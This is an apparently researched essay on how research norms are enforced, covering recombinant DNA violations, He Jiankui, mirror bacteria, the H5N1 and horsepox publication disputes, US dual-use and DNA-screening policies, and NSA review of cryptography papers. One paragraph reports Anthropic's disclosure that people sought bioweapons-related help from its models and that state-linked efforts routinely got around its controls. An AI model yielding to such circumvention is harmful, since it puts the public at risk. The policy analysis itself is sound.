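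NIH had decent reasons to be lenient in 1977. The original mistake seems to have been honest, and pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it. But when the body that enforces a norm also answers for its success, a violation embarrasses that body too, so NIH had an interest in keeping the affair quiet. Fredrickson was trying to persuade Congress to leave the guidelines flexible, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter law.

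Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers imaginary, fared worse even though he had followed the safety rules. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA funding for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had complied throughout and that the problem was paperwork. NIH could evidently impose a sanction quickly, but it acted in this case because of a missing form and a good deal of publicity.

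### Martin Cline

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's ethics committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated a woman in Israel and a sixteen-year-old girl in Italy. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished. He also used recombinant DNA after telling his collaborators and both patients that he would not.

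NIH still had authority over him when he worked abroad. The guidelines covered any experiment, anywhere, that used DNA molecules made with federal research money. Separate federal rules on human subjects covered researchers at any institution that had signed an agreement to follow them, whoever paid for the work.

Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who was also interested in gene therapy, heard them and told John Fletcher, the bioethicist at NIH's hospital. Fletcher tracked Cline down by phone at a hotel in Montreal, and Cline denied everything. In September the NIH official in charge of protecting human subjects wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask what had happened, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* put the story on its front page.

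UCLA then asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief, as The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported, and he later resigned the post. NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years, he had to attach NIH's investigation report to any application for NIH money or for permission to work with recombinant DNA or human subjects. In the Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982), a UCLA investigator, evidently Cline, appealed the withholding of $162,283 for violations of the recombinant DNA and human-subjects rules.

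Cook-Deegan considers the punishment swift and fair, and thinks the damage to Cline's reputation hurt most. If Cline was seeking fame, that was a fitting penalty. But colleagues could only gossip until an official investigation established the facts. The attached report then put the finding before every committee that judged his work. The two patients survived, but the sanctions came after their treatment and could not protect them from it.

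### He Jiankui and the limits of peer pressure

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke a norm that had even broader support. NIH had long refused to consider proposals for inheritable changes to human genes, and Germany had made such changes a crime. In 2015 an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences declared that using edited embryos to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos.

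Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and some urged him to stop, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. As in the UCSF and Cline cases, a journalist exposed the work, this time by finding records in a clinical trial register. Provincial investigators later found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, evaded supervision and forged an ethics approval. He therefore needed no research funder who could have refused him, and his university learned of the work too late to stop him.

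The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The judges relied on a general law on medical practice because China did not make implanting an edited embryo a specific crime until 2021. Legal authority made up for the lack of other means of control, but only after the children had been born.

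Scientists acting alone could have done much less to either man. They could argue with him, decline to collaborate, refuse to print his papers and shun him afterwards. Pollack's call to Berg in 1971 shows that argument can be enough when the listener shares the worry. But when Fletcher called Cline, Cline lied, and Fletcher had no power to see his records. Rejection by journals would not have silenced He, who announced his results in online videos and at a conference. Peers' one advantage over the official bodies was that they heard first. Anderson passed on what he had heard to an institution that could act on it, but the people He had confided in did not, and it was not obvious whom they should have told.

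### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have returned to the approach of 1974 to deal with mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Most biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which are useful in research and may make good drugs. A mirror bacterium, built entirely from these opposite forms, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria.

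In December 2024, 38 researchers called for nobody to create mirror organisms, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported. They included the immunologists Ruslan Medzhitov and Yasmine Belkaid and, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics centre, several people who had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. The group's one exception was if compelling evidence emerged that mirror organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also asked funders not to support such work, Common Dreams reported, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life.

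Official bodies have been slower to commit themselves. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The main British public funder, UK Research and Innovation, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, but neither this warning nor UNESCO's recommendation binds laboratories.

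David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger of mirror life. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he points out that short mirror-image proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant microbes and diseases that jump from animals to be worse threats. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports his complaint that the warning paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond. Medzhitov replied that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an accident could devastate the world. His reply supports caution under uncertainty but doesn't settle Perrin's biological points. That will take experiments on mirror molecules,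 some of which are now getting grants.

Supporters of the norm also disagree about where it should begin. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make useful molecules easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror cell closer. The biosecurity researcher Paul-Enguerrand Fady would prefer that nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company working on mirror molecules, wants the line drawn well before the final step, so that there is still room for correction if someone crosses it. Until the field settles this, a critic could not easily show that someone working on mirror ribosomes had violated the norm.

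As of mid-2026, no sanction specific to mirror life existed. According to BBC Science Focus, the options under discussion included a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. A presentation to the National Academies also suggested monitoring purchases of short strands of mirror DNA. NIH could refuse to fund a mirror-life project, but it is arguable whether its existing guidelines would cover one. They define modified synthetic DNA partly by its ability to pair with natural DNA, and mirror DNA generally cannot do this.

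Supporters of the norm have so far had to give up little, because experts think a mirror cell is at least a decade away and nobody is known to be trying to build one. The recombinant DNA pause asked scientists to stop experiments they could already do. Mirror life will be a comparable test only when a laboratory can build a mirror cell and wants to. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends overseeing the raw materials and enabling technologies before then. Controls on suppliers could stop a privately funded laboratory that had no grant to lose, unless it could make the materials itself or buy them in a country without such controls.

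## Virology: the bird flu and horsepox papers

NIH's conditions for recombinant DNA research covered experiments but not publication. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams of virologists finished papers that many experts considered too dangerous to print in full. The US government could only ask the teams and the journals to cut details. Just over three months later, its advisers dropped the request.

The papers were about H5N1, a strain of bird flu. People rarely catch it, but in 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate among those who did at about 60%. H5N1 rarely spread between people, and virologists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily.

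### The H5N1 dispute

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately produced H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Lewis and colleagues date the controversy from September 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. In October, Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*.

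The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to assess both manuscripts. The board unanimously advised that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December the health department passed this advice to the authors and editors. In its press statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the department called the recommendations "non-binding". The next month, board members wrote in *Science* that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before.

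On 20 January 2012, before either journal had published its paper, the authors and other flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on any work with the strains that already spread between ferrets. The US agencies that funded or conducted such research said they would observe the pause too.

WHO, by contrast, worried about the sharing of virus samples. Flu researchers depend on samples from the countries where H5N1 circulates, and both teams had received theirs through a WHO network. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which those countries share samples and receive a share of the benefits. WHO warned that the new research must not undermine this framework. Withholding the results could also have looked like a breach of the agreement, because the countries that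 supplied the viruses were among those most in need of the findings.

At a WHO meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. They then revised their manuscripts. WHO advised publishing both papers in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers and a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications, provided he added nothing that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

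The split was partly over a matter of fact. The majority thought the mutations Fouchier described did not appear to produce a virus with both properties. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would immediately help someone planning an attack. If 18 experts with the same manuscript and the same briefing couldn't agree on this, an author or editor working alone could easily get it wrong. The unilateralist's curse is worst in cases like this, where the harm is arguable.

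The majority also had practical reasons to publish. New information suggested that knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and the board feared that American redactions would damage cooperation with other countries. Kawaoka believed the board had changed its mind because it better understood the work's public health value.

On 20 April the health secretary accepted the recommendations. The Dutch government had tried to bring Fouchier's work under export control, which would have given it legal authority that NSABB never had. Both papers were eventually published.

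### Why the board had little hold

A 1985 presidential directive limited what the government could do to the authors. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that the directive bars restrictions on the conduct or reporting of federally funded research unless the government has classified the work or a statute provides otherwise. Classification would have kept the findings from many of the health officials who needed them. Without it, the government could do little more than make a request.

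American export law would not have helped much either. The rules that cover most pathogens exempt published information, so a researcher who is free to publish can escape them by publishing. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the National Academies, warned that stricter rules might encourage researchers to use this exemption to avoid a security review.

NSABB also reviewed the work too late. By the time it saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed, Fouchier had told a conference about them, and the journals' reviewers had read the details. Each team had already spent its grant on the work. NIH still had some influence over the researchers because they would want more grants, but it had attached no conditions about publication to the existing ones. The board itself concluded that someone should identify hazardous work early in the research rather than when a paper is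 ready to print.

The December advice also depended on a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them, and none existed. The government said it was working on one, but at the end of March the board was still calling for it and noting that many of the obstacles were legal. Without it, cutting the details from the papers would have kept them from flu surveillance laboratories as well as from terrorists, which probably made full publication look better than it had in December.

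Even so, the request had some effect. Two leading journals held striking papers for months, and the authors paused their experiments and rewrote their manuscripts, without a legal order from NSABB. Editors had shown Breit's committee similar deference in 1940, when the war kept everyone in agreement. This time, the virologists, WHO and eventually most of NSABB came to think that withholding the results would do more harm than good.

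### What one journal's refusal is worth

Journals had already agreed to screen submissions for dangerous papers in the 2003 *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Its signatories recognized a basic weakness in screening, since scientists also share results through seminars, meetings and online posting.

Experience since then suggests that editors seldom reject a paper because it is hazardous. In 2012, *Nature*'s editors adopted a general policy of not cutting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, speaking for the journal, told the National Academies in 2016 that six recent papers had needed a technical assessment of their risks, and that *Nature* had rejected none of them on those grounds. The papers may not have been dangerous enough to reject, but Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on NSABB, doubted that editors and reviewers had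 the training to judge that, and thought it unfair to ask them to.

A team synthesized horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, with private money, so it did not need a public funder to approve the project. Other journals reportedly declined the team's paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. If the reports are right, the refusals delayed the paper and perhaps denied the team some prestige, but they did not stop the result from becoming public.

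The unilateralist's curse also applies to journal editors, because a hazardous paper needs only one of them to accept it. Suppose ten journals might consider the paper, and each has a 90% chance of rejecting it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an author who tries them all has about a 65% chance of getting it published. To bring that down to 10%, each journal would have to reject such papers about 99% of the time.

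Editors could make better decisions by relying on the same advice, because they would no longer be deciding independently. NSABB's recommendation worked somewhat like this in 2011, because it went to *Science* and *Nature* at the same time. But an author can also post a manuscript to a preprint server, making it public before any outside review. Inder Verma of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asked the National Academies what anyone should do about such papers.

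The 2013 botulinum paper, by contrast, left out a sequence because the team wanted to withhold it, and this required only the journal's consent. But a commentary quoted by Lewis and colleagues objects that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Even if the botulinum team had no such motives, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a team is withholding a sequence for safety or to hold back its rivals.

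Lewis and colleagues think there was a fairly good case for at least limited disclosure, because the toxin was more plausible as a weapon of terror than as the cause of a global catastrophe. They would set a higher bar for publishing results like those of an Australian team, which reported in 2001 that its altered mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice. The worry was that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realizing the danger.

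### What the funder could do

The government used its role as funder to respond while the H5N1 dispute was still going on. On 29 March 2012, as NSABB was meeting, the government issued its first policy on what it called dual use research of concern, meaning research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. A second policy in 2014 gave universities duties too. Together, the two formed the list-based policy described earlier, which covered 15 pathogens and toxins. An agency that found a risk had to agree on a plan with the researcher or the university, and the plan could include how and when to publish.

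These policies moved the review to before funding, when the researcher still needed money. The health department went further for H5N1, requiring its own approval before it funded work expected to make certain bird flu viruses transmissible in mammals. Lewis and colleagues report that the moratorium on this type of research had mostly ended by 2018, with new policies for vetting proposals before funding, including 2017 guidance on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

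The policies may not have made much difference in ordinary laboratories. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that few of his colleagues knew much about NSABB or security concerns, and that a scientist could have a very successful career without ever dealing with them. A university that broke the rules could in principle lose federal funding, but the National Academies found it unclear whether it would face any other sanction. Institutions without government money were exempt.

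The rules then changed quickly. A 2024 policy combined the existing ones. It also barred federal money for the work it covered in seven countries, including China and Russia (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). On 10 January 2025, NIH published instructions for applying the policy. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by making it spread more easily. Two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions and stopped accepting applications for such work (NIH, *Implementation Update*).

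In June NIH ended support for existing projects that involved dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest of this research until a new policy was ready. NIH applied this sanction within weeks, and NSABB could never have imposed it.

But deciding which projects to suspend was difficult. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics noted that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH had been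 reluctant to punish a clear breach of its own guidelines in 1977, but in 2025, under orders from the White House, it stopped work that its own specialists thought the rules did not cover.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026 replaces all the earlier policies and abandons their list of organisms. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research aims at, or has a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen, and the possible harms explicitly include information hazards. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, so in the United States a funding sanction now backs the appeal that biologists made in 2024.

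Research that might have one of these outcomes can still get money if a single independent review body finds that it does not meet the definition. The checks work as follows:

1. The scientist attests in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and a designated official at the university certifies it.
2. If it might, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts assess its risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes.
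3. The review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. The university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of the banned research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

A violator can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and the government may hold the university responsible as well. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is harmless. If these audits were the only way to expose a false one, the chance of detection would be at most one in four, and by the condition *d* × *S* > *G* the sanction would have to be more than four times as large as the scientist's gain from lying. Five years without federal money would probably meet that test for most academic biologists, but it would matter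 very little to a company that had never applied for a grant.

The policy acknowledges that it does not reach all American research, and that doing so would take a new law. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent checks, though refusing might affect their chances of getting such funding later. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must look for hazardous projects paid for by others and report them every year. A private sponsor could therefore escape the funding ban by working with a university, but would find it harder to hide the work from the government.

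Controls on publication remain largely voluntary. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for this research, and editors could consider reviewing it more strictly than usual. But a funding agency can now make it a condition of a grant that researchers take precautions with information, such as warning a journal before submitting a paper. If NIH had attached such a condition to the H5N1 grants, it would have had a contract to rely on in December 2011 as well as an advisory board.

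The new system was not fully working by late 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to tell universities how to apply the policy. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the suspended NIH projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

### Virologists' objections

Many virologists think such restrictions lead to more deaths by slowing preparation for the next pandemic. In the H5N1 case, they argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, since a strain with several of them might be getting closer to spreading among people. All of Fouchier's mutations already existed in nature, though not together in one strain.

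The six dissenters on NSABB gave the best reply. They argued that viruses in the wild might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, so watching for the published mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. They accepted that the data might be useful eventually but doubted that this would happen soon. Their argument is persuasive that any benefits would be slow to arrive, but less persuasive as a reason never to publish, because better surveillance would weaken it.

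The American Society for Microbiology objects more broadly to the 2026 policy. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and defences against bioweapons. Safer facilities help prevent accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result.

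Vague wording is a more serious problem because it affects people on both sides. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in a report carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The earlier policies had clear lists, but these left gaps and also caught harmless work. The review body could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its reasoning, and it must report on its recommendations every year. Until it has decided a fair number of cases, cautious scientists will probably avoid borderline work.

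Campbell suggested that restriction might also discourage young scientists from entering the field, because they would face delays and doubt whether they could publish and get credit. Imperiale answered that a government could slow access to dangerous information for a time without suppressing it forever. Others at the same National Academies workshops pointed out that many countries now fund this research and can publish whatever they like. That limits what a single government can achieve. But both 2011 teams had NIH money, so at least in that case the American funder could have set terms for a Dutch laboratory.

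### Vetted readers, DNA suppliers and AI

Managed access can preserve some of the benefits that virologists fear losing. Researchers publish most of a study and share the sensitive details only with vetted people. NSABB wanted this in 2012, and a 2025 paper in *Science* on AI-designed proteins and DNA screening was published this way.

Campbell had raised practical objections to the idea. Someone has to hold the data, set the criteria for access and decide who meets them, and it is hard to see how a result could stay confidential once a whole university or public health laboratory had it. He also worried that other scientists could not check findings they could not see, a concern that the botulinum case bore out. These difficulties are smallest when only a few known organizations need the details, such as companies that screen DNA orders. For H5N1, the readers would have included health agencies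 in many countries, some of which had poor relations with the United States.

The DNA companies are a possible choke point, because most biologists buy synthetic DNA rather than make it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, check every order of 50 or more DNA letters against sequences of concern, and report suspicious orders. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will also have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

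The penalties again depend on federal money. A certified supplier may choose to screen all its customers but isn't required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A privately funded team like the one that made horsepox could buy from such a supplier without breaking the policy. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation. They have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, since firms that screen currently compete with firms that save money by not screening.

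AI creates a gap in oversight even for researchers with federal grants. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The government's July policy applies when someone proposes to make a dangerous design in the laboratory, but purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor the field.

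The case for drawing the line there is reasonable, since a design on a computer infects nobody and the same tools may help produce vaccines and drugs. But the designer can post the design online, and the funding rules apply only if a federally funded institution then tries to build it. Researchers from six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, warned in 2026 that developers often release biological AI models without basic safety assessments. They were particularly concerned about training models on data that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility. Restricting those data would be a form of managed access that takes effect before a dangerous model exists.

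AI companies already restrict some biological questions, with mixed results. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic had trouble determining what the users intended, and said that research efforts linked to hostile states routinely got around its controls. It concluded that safe access would require checking users' accounts and institutions. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the government to review the most powerful models for national security risks. It now does this only when a company volunteers.

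## Cryptography and the NSA: voluntary review from 1977 to the 1990s

Three decades before the dispute over the flu papers, the National Security Agency (NSA) also found it could do little more than ask scientists not to publish. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. From the early 1950s until about 1970, it had a near-monopoly on American cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. When university researchers began studying the subject, the agency tried export law, patent law, research grants and persuasion, and ended up with a voluntary review that lasted about ten years.

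### The end of a monopoly

The monopoly existed because only governments could afford serious cryptography and hardly anyone else wanted it, but computers changed that. According to the NSA's once-secret history of the period, Lloyds Bank asked IBM in 1971 how to secure its cash dispensers, and IBM formed a group to encrypt bank transactions. Academics could work on the underlying mathematics without equipment, jobs or clearances from the agency.

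In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to write in code had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In the new scheme, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt those messages. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon devised a practical version called RSA. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. They offered to mail their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts, received 7,000 requests.

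The NSA considered Diffie and Hellman's technique classified, even though it accepted that they had found it without access to secrets. It said that cryptographers doing classified work had discovered the RSA method five years before the MIT team. The agency could keep its own people quiet but could not prevent outsiders from rediscovering their work.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives several reasons for the NSA to worry about published research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or realize that their existing ones were weak. Publication might also expose American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

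### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's history says he acted on his own, and a Senate committee reached the same conclusion.

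Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer advised that publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. As Hellman remembers it, the lawyer added that Stanford would defend them but "we can't go to jail for you". The students were not Stanford employees, which would have made it harder for the university to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman therefore gave their talks while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action, and the letter's main effect was that the *New York Times* covered the research.

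Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. Their refusal was understandable, since a list of forbidden topics would have shown outsiders where to look, but it left even cooperative researchers unable to know what would count as a violation.

Patent law gave the government more power, but only over people who applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent on it. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It did not say why, for how long, or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After widespread protests,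 the government lifted both orders within the year.

Grants looked like a better point of control, because federal agencies paid for most academic cryptography. But many grant officials came from universities and sympathized with the researchers. In the spring of 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to show the NSA proposals on cryptography, but said it would not accept unexplained objections. The NSA also could not always spot a dangerous proposal. It had reviewed the application for the work that led to RSA and returned it without comment because the wording was so general.

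In 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals from Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared that his work would be classified, and the dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* compared the dispute to the moments when physicists and biologists had come under government control.

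NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest, but on new terms. Adleman had to report any result that might need classifying, let NSF review it before publication, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the wording and pointed out that it already sent the NSA its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated different terms for Rivest, who got his grant in September 1981. Even Adleman's clause could only delay a paper, and the government would have had to classify the paper to suppress it.

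The agency may have had more success with military funders. The Office of Naval Research, which had helped fund RSA, promised Inman that it would coordinate future grants with the NSA. Funders rarely have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders cannot tell how much research this stopped.

### Inman's appeal

Inman also sought a new law, and the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison terms for violators. The agency's history calls the draft "basically dead on arrival". Congress and the Carter White House wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and research, and around the same time Carter gave the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting communications unrelated to national security.

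The NSA was left with persuasion. Its director, Admiral Inman, visited the University of California, Berkeley, where he and a room of hostile professors talked past each other for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about the danger. They began to discuss compromises and asked for a broker both sides could trust. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning of "serious dangers" if cryptologic information spread unchecked.

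Inman also had to overcome suspicion about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the government had adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and that banks widely used. IBM designed it with the NSA's help. Hellman and others argued that its key, a string of 56 binary digits, was too short. Each digit removed halves the number of possible keys, so cutting the key from 64 digits to 56 made it 256 times easier to try them all. Inman said in his speech that accusations of tampering were "totally false". This was misleading. According to the agency's history, the NSA had pressed IBM for a key of only 48 digits and settled for 56, though it also strengthened the cipher against other kinds of attack. Still, researchers had good reason to doubt that the agency's advice was purely about safety, since the NSA gained from weak ciphers.

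### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, acted as the broker. In 1980 it set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring all authors to submit cryptography papers to the agency, but rejected the idea. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily if submission was voluntary.

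In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce which topics it wanted to see. An author would send a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome or decline to take part.

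By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through review. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and the authors and the agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. According to the agency's history, reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. In one case the agency helped Shamir get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted. The field then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency probably saw a good share of the work.

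Davida cast the group's only vote against the plan. In a minority report he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Voluntary review never became compulsory, but his first objection was sound. RSA, for example, came from a question about prime numbers, and the agency's own reviewers had missed its importance.

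The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it disliked the precedent and saw a risk in reviewing a paper for security while a journal was already considering it. It most feared a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that would slip past the system, and thought this more likely as companies drew more people into the field. Voluntary review was badly suited to catching such a paper, because its author would have the most to gain from publishing quickly and would lose nothing by not submitting it for review. Hellman also pointed out that researchers barred from publishing would "give 100 talks" first.

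Even so, many researchers cooperated in good faith. Hellman had come to accept that the NSA had a legitimate interest in his work, and he voted for the voluntary review plan. He was also among the first to apply when the agency began to fund unclassified research. But letting the NSA read a paper is a much smaller concession than withholding it, and few authors had to decide whether to withhold one.

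### The Merkle paper

In 1989 the agency did object to a paper by Merkle, who was by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The paper described two ciphers that ran quickly in ordinary software, when most encryption still needed special hardware. It also described a hash function, which reduces a long document to a short fingerprint that reveals tampering. Xerox showed the paper to the government because it wanted an export licence for a program. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had told them it would prefer the paper not to appear. The NSA said it had no record of a review.

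Xerox did not publish the paper, but Merkle had already sent copies to colleagues for comment, and one colleague passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. Gilmore had described rumours of the designs two weeks earlier in *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems* (Gilmore, 1989), a post on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. On 13 July he posted the paper itself, which reached more than 8,000 sites around the world.

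In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) claimed that the NSA had threatened to take its business away from Xerox. Xerox's vice president for research denied that the agency's pressure had played any part. If Gilmore was right, the NSA had an effective sanction, but only against a company that wanted its contracts. Gilmore wrote that "I do not sell anything to the NSA," and the paper was neither classified nor paid for by the government. He also offered printed copies for $10, because the export rules exempted anything that the public could buy.

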